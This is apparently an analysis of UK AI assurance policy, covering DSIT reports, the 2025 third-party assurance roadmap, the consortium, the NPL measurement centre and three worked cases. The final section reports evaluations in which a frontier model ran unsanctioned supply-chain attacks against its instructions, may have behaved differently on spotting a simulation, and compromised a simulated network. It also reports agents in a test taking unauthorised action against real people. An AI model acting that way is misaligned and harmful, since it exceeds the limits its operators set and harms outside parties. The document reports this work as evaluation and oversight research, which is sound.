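DSIT's argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities than the department suggested. A company may train its chatbot to refuse requests for attack code, and a tester who sees only the refusals learns little about what the model could do if somebody got past them. Of the 524 suppliers, 225 (about 43%) are developers, which puts them in the position of assessing products that they or their competitors make.

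DSIT proposed no right of access for assessors. It promised a roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of 2024, but the government did not publish it until September 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026, extends the argument for third-party assurance to frontier AI developers. It recommends that independent experts verify these developers' safety and security claims, as in industries where auditors review confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

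### Binding rules for a handful of companies

Three passages in the November report concern powerful models, and the most important is the plan for binding requirements on a few developers. DSIT wrote that the rules would build on the voluntary commitments companies made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, strengthen the role of AISI, and apply alongside the context-based approach.

The passage appears in the discussion of demand, where DSIT explains that firms buy more assurance when they understand what the law expects of them. That reasoning suggests that a law on frontier models would create customers for assuring them. But AISI was the only body DSIT mentioned in connection with the new rules, and DSIT didn't say whether independent firms could do any of the checking. If AISI did all of it, the law would create almost no work for the 524 suppliers.

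In *Where are we now with AI assurance*, a February 2025 article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, an interviewee named Gordon expected a law towards the end of that year. He thought it would build on AISI's work, concentrate on frontier models, and influence other rules affecting the assurance industry. By September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

### AISI, the grants and the promised update

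In the second passage, Action 3, DSIT planned for the RTA and AISI to "work together" on assurance research, development and adoption, because more capable AI would need new techniques to evaluate it. Besides the extra money for AISI's Systemic Safety Grant programme, DSIT promised an unspecified amount to stimulate the assurance market and said it would consider capital investment or new grants.

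DSIT presents AISI as a research partner, not as the body that deals with particular models or risks, although this reads like a handover. The grant programme funds research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI, which is a different purpose from AISI's testing. Extra money for the programme would not have paid for more tests of frontier models.

*Assuring growth*, published in July 2024 by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had proposed more direct measures. It recommended that ministers spend £10 million of AISI's budget on seed funding for assurance technology and give the companies developing it free access to public computing power. It also proposed £50 million for prizes and payments tied to technical goals. DSIT's plan also aimed to bring AISI and the market closer together, but it gave no sums, recipients or technical goals.

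There was a good case for connecting standards work with model evaluation. ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* quotes an expert named Thomas, who said that standards bodies had spent a decade on trustworthy AI but "haven't really engaged with foundation model governance". Meanwhile, national safety institutes had been working out how to evaluate the newest models. He wanted standards bodies to turn the institutes' findings into practices that ordinary assessors could use. DSIT could have included this in Action 3 but did not.

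The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised a public update on its options for growing the market by spring 2025. As of June 2026, the report's page listed no changes since publication on 6 November 2024, though officials could have given the update elsewhere. The first published plan that clearly fits the description is the £11 million innovation fund, which the government announced in September 2025, after the deadline. By then the RTA, one of the two partners in Action 3, no longer existed.

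### External scrutiny of public language models

The third passage is a box about "public-facing" models and services, with social media platforms and publicly accessible large language models as its two examples. DSIT argues that outside scrutiny of them is "critical" because policymakers, civil society and users should be able to influence how companies train and deploy such models. This is the closest the report comes to saying that independent bodies should assure general-purpose models.

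The box covers models that the public can access, regardless of their capability. It would therefore exclude Claude Mythos Preview, which has a restricted release, but include a much weaker free chatbot. The reason for this criterion is accountability to users, which makes sense for social media, but public access isn't a good way to identify the most dangerous models.

DSIT proposes giving researchers access to data from these services, which could help them understand the "capabilities and controllability of models". Because such data often includes personal or commercially confidential information, the department recommends privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow people to analyse data without seeing all of it. It cites AISI's partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops this kind of software, and similar work under the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against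 terrorist content online.

Records of what people have asked a chatbot can reveal attempts at misuse and how often the safeguards failed, but they can't reliably show what the model would do for a skilled attacker who has not yet tried. On the four questions, the box names general-purpose models, implies a risk with the word "controllability", describes a way to get access rather than a test, and gives AISI a supporting role but no duty.

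### AI Management Essentials

On the day it published the market report, DSIT began a consultation on *AI Management Essentials* (2024), a questionnaire for companies to assess their own policies under ten headings, including fairness, risk assessment and data protection. DSIT drew the questions from the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, the EU AI Act and a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST. The tool was voluntary and led to no certificate, and DSIT said it was not designed to evaluate AI products.

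No question in the draft mentions general-purpose or frontier models, even though the EU AI Act has specific duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. A few questions come close:

- **Question 5.5** asks whether a firm has defined "risk thresholds or critical conditions" at which it would have to stop developing or using a system. Frontier developers' safety policies often contain thresholds of this kind, but a firm could answer "yes" on the basis of any threshold, such as a certain number of customer complaints. A firm that has no process for repairing system failures skips the question altogether.
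- **Question 7.2** asks firms that buy pre-trained systems whether they have records of all the data used to train them.
- **Question 7.3** asks whether they have examined that data for harmful or unfair bias, for instance by reviewing the supplier's own bias audits.

The last two questions, on building on somebody else's model, cover training data and bias but not what the model can do. A firm that answers "not for any" to 7.2 is told to skip 7.3, which is about checking its supplier. Companies seldom disclose all the data behind their leading models, so a small business using one would usually give that answer and miss 7.3.

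In the introduction, DSIT pointed the largest developers to a reporting framework that the OECD was preparing for companies developing "the most advanced AI systems", under a code of conduct agreed by the G7. The tool therefore refers these developers to an international organisation rather than to AISI.

According to DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool* page, the consultation drew 65 responses from businesses, trade associations, professional bodies, universities and legal services. The government published its response on 6 February 2026, about a year after the consultation closed. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* reports that most respondents liked the tool but found that it tried to serve too many kinds of organisation. Some pointed out that firms using pre-trained models often can't see the supplier's internal processes or training data, and so can't answer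 questions about them. Others wanted more on monitoring, staff skills, ethics and the law. The summary doesn't mention any requests for questions about dangerous capabilities.

DSIT decided not to publish the tool. It plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI, which would not be aimed at companies that develop AI. A small firm that builds a product on a frontier model might still find it useful, but DSIT has not said whether the guidance will explain what to ask the model's supplier.

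## The 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance and its delivery in 2026

DSIT published its roadmap for third-party assurance on 3 September 2025, about eight months after its own deadline. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, signed the foreword. Most of the roadmap is about how buyers can tell good assessors from bad ones. The most capable models come up mainly near the end, under the heading of innovation, where the government explains the £11 million fund and the limits of AISI's work.

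### What holds back independent assessors

The UK government wanted more independent assessors partly because the public cares as much about who checks an AI product as about how they check it. It said third-party firms make up a small part of the assurance market, and it named four barriers: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation.

Quality is a barrier because buyers can't easily judge an assessor. Some organisations offer certificates of competence in AI assurance, but UKAS has not accredited any of them. Standards for AI systems and for the people who check them are still in development.

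Small assurance firms told officials that they struggle to recruit people who know enough about machine learning, law and governance at once. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute studied what AI auditors need to know and concluded that auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. They also concluded that every auditing role needs knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and particular sectors. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

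The skills listed by the UK government suit someone who audits lending software, but they don't include the subject expertise found in AISI's red teams, which have experts who can tell whether a model's answer about a toxin would help someone make it. A future qualification based on these findings might therefore not show that its holder can test for dangerous capabilities.

Companies withhold information for commercial reasons, because they prioritise releasing the product, or because they don't realise what risks their systems pose. Some also worry that giving an assessor more than the job requires could expose their systems to attack.

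The UK government expected new AI capabilities to need new tests, but judged that the market had only weak incentives to invest in them. Assessors often see little of how developers build AI, and the UK had few forums where assessors and developers could do research together.

### Two counts of firms and two forecasts

In her foreword, Clark wrote that over 524 companies operate in the UK's assurance market. A few paragraphs later, the UK government gave "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms", citing the same November 2024 study that the 524 comes from, and did not explain the difference. No combination of the study's four supplier types adds up to 161, so the smaller number can't be a total for some of those types. It may count only firms headquartered in the UK, while 524 includes foreign firms that sell there, in which case fewer than a third of the suppliers would be British. Neither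 number is a count of independent assessors, the firms the roadmap is meant to help.

The two forecasts for 2035 are easier to reconcile because they rest on different assumptions. The November study's £6.53 billion assumes that the market keeps growing at its recent rate, while the roadmap's £18.8 billion assumes that the country overcomes the barriers to widespread use of AI. The government left out the lower figure. On the day of publication, Clark's foreword treated the higher figure as a minimum, putting the market at "over £18.8 billion", while ministers told Parliament in DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) that it could be worth "as much as" that, which makes the figure a maximum.

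The UK government's larger forecast depends on removing barriers to the use of AI in general, but most of its actions address barriers to assurance. Ministers could therefore carry out the whole plan and still see a much smaller market than the larger forecast.

### Why the government chose a profession

The UK government considered three ways to show buyers that an assessor does good work.

| Route | Who or what earns the mark | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
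|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual assessor | Buyers can see that a firm employs qualified people | The courses and qualifications hardly exist yet |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms do the same job in the same way | It is slow and expensive, and the methods are still changing |
| Accreditation | An organisation that tests, inspects or certifies | UKAS vouches for its competence and impartiality | There are few standards to accredit it against |

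The roadmap chose the first option for the near term, mostly because the other two depend on unfinished standards. If an official body certifies a method, people may wrongly assume that experts agree on it. Certification also makes a method harder to update, and assessors often combine several methods for one client.

The government also warned of problems seen in cyber security, where approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average and the cost kept many firms out. A delay like that would be a serious problem for tests of frontier models, because AISI's first results on Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within weeks.

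Probably the best argument for certifying people first is that a qualified person can change methods without waiting for a new certificate, though the UK government didn't put it in those terms. The government modelled its approach on the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a general standard of competence and recognises specialisms within the field, but it thought a regulated professional body for AI assurance would be premature. The first professional certificate would probably be for AI auditors, since auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

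The weakness of this route is that a qualification is evidence about the assessor, and only indirectly about the assessor's tests. Two well-qualified auditors can still disagree about how much help with hacking a model may give if nobody has told them the limit.

The UK government excluded product certification from its plan in a single sentence, without giving a reason. It added that its plans would complement a certification regime for AI products "should a regime emerge". The exclusion follows fairly naturally from the rest of the plan, because a certifier needs a standard to certify against and the government had just written that it was unclear what standards AI systems should meet. Even if every part of the plan succeeded, it would not lead to an official mark that a particular frontier model is safe.

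### Levels of access and the enclave pilot

The UK government listed five kinds of information that an assessor might need:

- the system's requirements, including the limits on what it should do and how people should use it
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm behind the model, and the model's parameters
- arrangements for monitoring the system and changing it after release
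- documents on how the organisation manages it

Access ranges from "white box", where the assessor can examine the inner workings, to a minimal level, where the assessor sees only relevant documents. The government described the two ends of this range but left the consortium to work out which kind of assurance needs which level.

Intermediate levels of access matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities. An assessor who has only documents can confirm that the developer carried out a test, and one who has the public product can count its refusals. To find out what the model could do without its safeguards, the assessor probably needs a version with them turned off, which a developer can provide without revealing the parameters. A useful map of access requirements would have to include that option.

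To address companies' worries about confidentiality, the UK government suggested secure technical environments, transparency standards and official guidelines on sharing information. As an example of a secure environment, it cited a pilot in which AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined had created "secure enclaves for AI evaluation".

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from whoever runs the machine. In an evaluation, the developer can load its model and the tester can load its questions, and each receives only the results they agreed to release. This suits tests for dangerous capabilities particularly well, because the developer wants to protect a valuable model and the tester may have questions about weapons that should not leave government. Enclaves may suit fixed sets of questions better than red teaming, in which testers decide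 what to try next based on what they have just seen.

The government described the pilot in one sentence and did not report which model the partners used, what they tested or whether commercial assessors could use the same arrangement. The pilot is evidence that a leading developer and AISI were willing to try the idea, but it doesn't give independent firms access. An enclave also can't help an assessor if the developer refuses to work with them.

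The UK government described IEEE 7001:2021, a transparency standard from an engineers' association, as requiring all government-funded AI systems to meet appropriate transparency standards. A technical standard can't impose that duty by itself, because it binds only those required by law or contract to follow it.

### What the innovation section changes

The section on innovation begins with the UK government's prediction that transformative AI, which performs at human level or above across most cognitive tasks, "looks increasingly likely to emerge in the near future". The government gave no date or source for the prediction, but gave it as the reason for paying for new kinds of assurance. In February 2024, it had mentioned extreme risks from AI as the subject of a debate before turning to more immediate concerns. Nineteen months later, it was planning for the possibility that extremely capable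 systems could arrive soon.

The government said transformative AI would bring "novel and emerging risks" but did not specify whether it meant help with weapons, cyber attacks, loss of human control or something else.

It then explained why AISI's work was not enough. AISI's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The UK government says it concentrates on security risks and on the evaluations that developers carry out, and does not deal with "assurance across the entire AI value chain". That chain runs from the developer that trains a model, through the company that builds it into a product, to the organisation that uses the product, such as an employer or hospital.

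The phrase about developers' evaluations is odd, because AISI runs its own tests. The government may have meant that AISI works with developers, who are at the start of the chain, or that it examines the developers' own tests. In either case, other assessors would have to cover the rest of the chain.

This arrangement differs from those in the 2024 documents. In February 2024, the government made AISI responsible for work on harmful capabilities, including producing new tools. In November, DSIT planned joint research between AISI and the RTA and promised binding rules for a few developers. The roadmap does not mention those rules. Instead, the government offered the assurance market money so that organisations throughout the chain could "identify and address the risks posed by high-capability AI systems", the first time in this series of documents that it had given a stated sum to commercial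 assurance of very capable AI.

Under the 2025 wording, whether a check falls to AISI or the market depends on its place in the supply chain as well as on the model and the risk. A bank that wants a check on its own chatbot should look to the market, even if AISI has tested the underlying model. The division is less clear if customers can trick the chatbot into writing attack code. This is a security risk from advanced AI, which seems to fall to AISI, but it arises in a finished product further along the chain. Bias in the underlying model is also a hard case, because it arises at the developer's end, where AISI works, but ministers have told AISI not to focus on bias.

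### What the fund leaves undefined

The UK government did not define "highly capable AI". In February 2024 it had defined "highly capable general-purpose AI" in nearly the same terms as frontier AI, but the roadmap drops "general-purpose" and doesn't refer to that definition. The fund might therefore also cover a powerful model built only for biology. It might also cover an ordinary commercial chatbot, since the government did not specify how capable a system must be.

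Ministers also described the fund's purpose in two ways. DSIT's statement to Parliament, like the roadmap's web page, named the eight sectors of the industrial strategy and left out the roadmap's focus on highly capable systems, though it did say the market had to be ready for rapid developments in AI. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) combines the two, describing solutions for highly capable systems in those eight sectors. That would suit a firm testing AI agents for banks, but a firm that wanted to test whether a model could help people make a weapon would have trouble showing which sector its work belonged to.

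The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition that ended in March 2025, had a clearer brief than the new fund. Applicants knew that the harm was bias and that the product would be a way of auditing for it. DSIT gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education. The UK government announced about 20 times as much money for the new fund but did not name a harm.

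The roadmap also left open who would set the criteria, although the CDEI had wanted the people relying on a check to have a say in them. The UK government asked the consortium for a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of information needs, none of which would set limits on a model's capabilities. Unless DSIT sets such limits as a condition of funding, the firms that build the new tools will set their own.

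For the innovation section, the answer on models is a qualified yes, because the section covers highly capable systems without defining them. The answers on risks and methods are both no. The answer on bodies is yes, because the UK government committed money and described AISI's role, but it did not give any body a duty to assure a frontier model.

### The consortium

DSIT launched the consortium in June 2026, nine months after announcing it. BCS chairs it, and techUK leads an advisory group for industry. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* gives the consortium's full name as the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium and names Kanishka Narayan as the minister who announced it.

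techUK listed three tasks for the first year:

- a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance
- a framework of the skills that different assurance roles require
- a map of the data and information that assessors need from their clients

These match the government's 2025 plan. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* also describes a broader aim of making assurance services more visible and credible.

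The third task matters most for frontier models, because it could establish what access a developer ought to give an outside tester. It would first produce a description of what assessors need. The UK government planned to turn this description into best practice guidelines later, and only then to "explore levers" for putting them into effect. None of these stages would legally require a developer to give outside testers access.

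BCS was an obvious choice of chair, but not a neutral one. The roadmap cites BCS's earlier call to register AI assurance professionals, and BCS welcomed the plan as reflecting its members' "long-standing recommendations". It now leads the design of a profession it had asked for and might one day help to regulate. techUK's members include firms that sell AI and firms that buy it, so they have an interest in how much information clients must hand over.

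The consortium had not announced a finished product by autumn 2026. *One year on* (2026), techUK's programme for a meeting on 28 September 2026, described all three tasks as "underway". The work is not late, because the first year runs until about June 2027. But the professional certificate comes after the first-year work, so buyers are unlikely to find an AI auditor certified under this scheme for some time.

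### The Centre for AI Measurement and the fund

The largest piece of delivery so far is a contract. On 7 January 2026, DSIT awarded the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) £10.5 million before VAT to run a Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030. The notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), sets out four tasks:

1. Create a centre of excellence to speed up the development of tools for testing AI.
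2. Run research on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems".
3. Help industry to develop and validate new assurance products.
4. Share knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners.

The second task keeps the 2025 focus on highly capable systems, again without defining them. The third addresses a gap DSIT noted in November 2024, when it wrote that the UK had no system for checking whether assurance tools work.

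NPL's expertise is useful here because measurement scientists define exactly what a test measures, estimate the uncertainty in the result and check that another laboratory would get the same answer. For example, AISI's ten attempts with Claude Mythos Preview left a wide range of possible success rates. With agreed methods, testers could work out how many attempts to make and how to report the remaining uncertainty. But NPL's methods can't determine what success rate is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm society will tolerate.

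NPL announced the Centre on 29 January 2026 as a "cornerstone" of the innovation fund. NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, expected the work to support economic growth and national security. The programme for NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, scheduled for 10 November 2026, lists the Centre's three areas of work as the science of measuring AI, help for industry, and coordination, and its description of them doesn't mention highly capable systems. AISI's deputy director for strategy, Oliver Jones, is due to speak on a panel at the launch, which is one of the few public signs of how AISI and the Centre will work together.

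NPL also ran a call for evidence, open until 9 October 2026, to help decide which testing problems the Centre takes on first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The questionnaire asks about "capability gaps", meaning things testers can't yet do, not things models can do. Its list of sectors has no separate entry for the creative industries, although they are one of the industrial strategy's eight sectors. Until NPL publishes its choices, it will be unclear whether the Centre will work on dangerous capabilities or mostly on accuracy and reliability in particular industries.

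DSIT awarded the contract without inviting rival bids, citing the absence of competition "for technical reasons" and the lack of reasonable alternatives. That justification is plausible for a national measurement institute, but the award could leave little money for other applicants. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the Centre is part of the £11 million fund. If the whole £10.5 million comes out of that fund, only about £500,000 remains, roughly the budget of the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

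It isn't clear how DSIT is funding the Centre. The award notice does not mention the fund, and the contract is worth £12.6 million including VAT, more than the fund's total. DSIT may be paying for part of the Centre from another budget.

The UK government had said the fund's first round would open for applications in spring 2026. The OECD entry, which an analyst updated on 28 July 2026, gives no round, terms or recipients. In September, techUK still planned to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". By then, there was therefore no public sign of an award to an assurance firm, or of rules on who could apply and for how much. In its launch programme, NPL promises information on "future funding and support opportunities", so the Centre may end up distributing some of the money itself.

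### Accreditation and the new commercial certificates

Two kinds of certificate have developed alongside the government's plan, the first of which covers companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation for the bodies that issue these certificates was still being piloted when the UK government published the roadmap. Buyers should therefore check whether UKAS has accredited the issuer for this particular standard, which they can do on CertCheck, UKAS's online service.

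The second kind applies to products, which the government had left out of its plans. Biometric Update reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI, the UK's national standards body, announced three new assessments on 14 October 2026. One prepares makers of biometric systems for EU rules, and the other two are more relevant to general-purpose models.

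BSI's performance assessment for large language models covers applications such as chatbots and summarising tools. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, and how toxic they are. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, rather than only the foundation model inside it. This fits the government's idea of assurance further along the value chain. A company could use the assessment to compare two versions of a customer service tool, but none of the reported measures would show whether the underlying model could write attack code.

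BSI's risk management assessment can cover a single model as well as a product. BSI uses a framework from the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 to examine how well the developer identifies and controls risks. A developer that passes receives a certificate and may use the BSI Mark of Trust. In principle, a frontier developer could apply and show how it manages the risk of misuse. The certificate's value would then depend on whether the assessor insisted on including that risk, so a buyer should ask for the technical report, which Biometric Update says comes with the certificate.

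### Where to look for later documents

Official responsibility for AI assurance has moved again. It had belonged to the adoption side of DSIT since January 2025, but the programme for the NPL launch lists the government's speaker, Catherine Page, as leading policy on AI adoption at a Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade. New guidance may therefore appear under the new department's name, and a search limited to DSIT could miss it.

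*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* is an undated framework for public sector teams that covers generative AI and "agentic" systems, which can act with some independence. It uses "testing" for checks on a whole system and "evaluation" for judging how well the model performs against agreed qualities. AISI uses "evaluation" for tests that need not end in a judgement, so a public body that asks a supplier for an evaluation should specify which kind it wants.

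## Three AI systems put through the documents

Someone who has to get an AI system checked needs to know which document applies, which technique to use, which standard to measure against, who does the work, and what the buyer or the public receives at the end. UK policy gives fairly complete answers for a tool that sifts job applications, and partial ones for a customer-service assistant built on another company's model. It gives very few for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026 and rated "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk.

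### A tool that sifts job applications

The February 2024 guidance applies here, and its worked example of a bias audit is almost the same case. It also states that anyone whose system uses personal data must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written account of the risks to the people the data describes. The employer completes this assessment first and then hires an outside auditor.

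In this example with invented numbers, the auditor runs the tool on 400 applications, 200 from group A (perhaps younger applicants) and 200 from group B (perhaps older applicants). The tool selects 60 people from group A and 36 from group B.

- Selection rate for group A: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Selection rate for group B: 36 ÷ 200 = 18%
- Ratio of the two rates: 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6

An applicant from group B is therefore 60% as likely to get through as one from group A. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.42 to 0.86. The tool very probably favours group A, but the auditor can't yet tell whether the gap is severe or fairly modest.

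The result also depends on what the auditor means by bias. Suppose that 100 people in group A and 60 in group B hold the qualification that the job advert asked for, and that the tool selected only qualified people. It chose 60 of the 100 in group A and 36 of the 60 in group B, which is 60% of each, so the ratio is now 1. The same decisions therefore show a large bias on one measure and none on the other. The auditor then has to ask whether the job needs the qualification, because an unnecessary requirement could itself be the source of the unfairness.

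The government's diagram on bias audits lists standards for each thing the auditor has to settle:

| What the auditor has to settle | Standards listed |
|---|---|
| What "bias" and "fairness" mean in this case | IEEE P7003, ISO/IEC TR 24027 |
| What processes the organisation has for responsible use | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Which methods and metrics to use | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC TS 12791 |
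| What result is acceptable | ISO/IEC TR 24027, ISO/IEC 12791 |

The last row lists the same two documents as the row above it, but omits "TS". "TR" stands for technical report, which international standards bodies publish to inform readers, not to set requirements. An auditor who checks the list to see whether 0.6 is a pass will find help with calculating the ratio but no figure to compare it with.

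Employment regulators in the United States have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, and the invented tool's ratio is below that. British equality law has no fixed ratio, so an employment tribunal would ask whether the tool put one group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer could justify it. The employer and the auditor therefore have to agree on a limit, knowing that a tribunal may later disagree.

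It is fairly easy to find someone to do the work. The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives the example of BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, which uses ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias consistently. Accredited auditors are harder to find. According to the 2024 guidance, UKAS can't accredit firms selling "assurance as a service" because of a conflict of interest.

At the end of the audit, the employer receives an analysis, recommendations and help with correcting the tool. In the government's example, nobody publishes the findings or tells the applicants about them. The guidance does suggest an appeals process for people affected by a system, which would be more useful to a rejected applicant than the audit report.

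### A customer-service assistant built on a foreign model

Suppose a British travel company pays an American developer for access to a general-purpose model. The company adds its refund policy, some instructions and a filter, and puts the result on its website to answer customers' questions. It sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, but never holds a copy of the model.

The February 2024 guidance applies again. The travel company controls the finished assistant and how its staff use it, and the guidance gives the company quite a lot to do on both.

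The company can commission a compliance audit to check its handling of customers' data against the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. According to a table in the guidance, it can use an algorithmic impact assessment to show that it understands the risks of a system it is buying. The table lists a UKAS-accredited body as the provider of this assessment but gives "(Self) assessment" against a toolkit as the measure, so the company can't tell whether its own staff may fill in the form.

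The company can also test the assistant's answers. The government recommends comparing performance with "clear performance benchmarks" but leaves the company to choose the benchmarks and the number of test questions. If testers put 300 questions to the assistant and find no seriously wrong answer, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions.) An assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month could then still give up to 500 customers a seriously wrong answer. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions with no seriously wrong answer, and even that assumes the test questions resemble what customers ask.

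The documents stop being useful when the travel company turns to the model and its training data. The government wrote that assurance of data and models is relevant to organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it. But neither the company nor an assessor it hires can inspect the data for bias or find out why the model gave a particular answer. They can only send in many prompts and study the output, as Resaro did with the Singapore testimonial tool.

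The consortium's work on access to information fits this case badly, because its guidelines will be for firms that use assurance services. Here that firm is the travel company, which is willing to share everything it has, but the missing information belongs to the developer. The developer hasn't hired the assessor and has no reason to read British guidelines about doing so. Unless the guidelines also cover suppliers, the travel company could follow them perfectly and the assessor would learn nothing more. The Alan Turing Institute recommended that security agencies write access into their contracts, and a large buyer might be able to do the same, but a travel company probably couldn't.

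The developer's location makes this worse. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports an October 2026 speech in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that foreign companies were developing much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy, public services and security. He also announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using these models. If a government institute can lose access to American models, a small assurance firm working for a travel company is in a much weaker position.

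The remaining evidence about the model is indirect. The developer may have a certificate for its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, and it may publish a system card reporting its own tests. AISI may have tested the same model for dangerous capabilities. None of this covers the assistant on the travel company's website. For that, the company could use BSI's assessment of language-model applications or a similar commercial service, which would give it a report on one version of the assistant. Customers would see the report only if the company published it.

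### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model with a known cyber risk. The relevant passages are the frontier box in the 2024 guidance and the innovation section of the 2025 roadmap, but neither contains a technique or standard to use on the model. Three organisations have nonetheless measured it.

The first was its developer, OpenAI, which reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the benchmark might have leaked into the model's training, so it built another from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which OpenAI wrote itself and which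 is the only threshold in the case.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither Astra nor the comparison model solved any at the "Elite" level. Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it had allowed. So commercial firms can do this kind of work, at least when the developer gives them access.

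AISI's findings, published on 28 September 2026, concern what Astra does when nobody has asked it to attack outsiders, rather than its capability. Testers gave the model difficult hacking exercises with a defined target and counted how often it tried to slip harmful code into software projects outside the exercise, known as a supply-chain attack. The tests ran entirely in simulation, with other language models simulating the network, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

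| Model | Runs with a complete supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These figures are from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). They match the rounded figures of 29%, 6% and 0% in AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026).

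The percentages do not predict how Astra will behave for customers, because AISI wrote its 100 scenarios to resemble situations likely to provoke the behaviour. It ran each scenario five times and tested GPT-5.5 on fewer of them. Some runs ended before the model had finished, which would push the rates down. Astra sometimes noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated, and this may have made it more likely to attack. Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour concerning, because the model broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real.

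The rate also depended on wording. In the ten scenarios that had most often triggered attacks by Astra in early tests, it attempted the most severe form of attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After AISI added one sentence that any customer could add, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 (about 8%). A limit on the acceptable rate would therefore have to specify the instructions, the safeguards and the kind of task as well as the model.

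If a security firm gave Astra 1,000 tasks like AISI's, without the extra sentence, 292 would end in an attack on an outsider at the rate AISI measured. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of these (an invented figure), about three would remain. The firm might accept that rate, but the volunteers who maintain the software projects probably wouldn't, and they have no part in the contract. Choosing between the two views is the same kind of decision as choosing a ratio in the recruitment audit, except that the recruitment auditor can agree a figure with an employer, and a tribunal might review it. None of the UK assurance documents gives an acceptable rate for Astra or names anyone to set one, and AISI's report doesn't propose one.

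On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network named Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer version. The network was better defended than the one Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and AISI had not planted a way in. But it had no human security team, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, warns against reading the result as proof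 that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

A company considering buying access to Astra would find these results hard to combine. OpenAI also reported that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take damaging or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, which came from a hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed. An insurer that wants help with paperwork should probably give more weight to OpenAI's tests, and a firm that wants automated security testing to AISI's. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

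The buyer also could not easily commission a test like the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s from an ordinary assurance firm. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. By October it was reporting that it had made security changes to its test environment and had more work to do. The secure enclaves in the 2025 roadmap are meant to protect confidential material, not to keep an AI agent inside the test.

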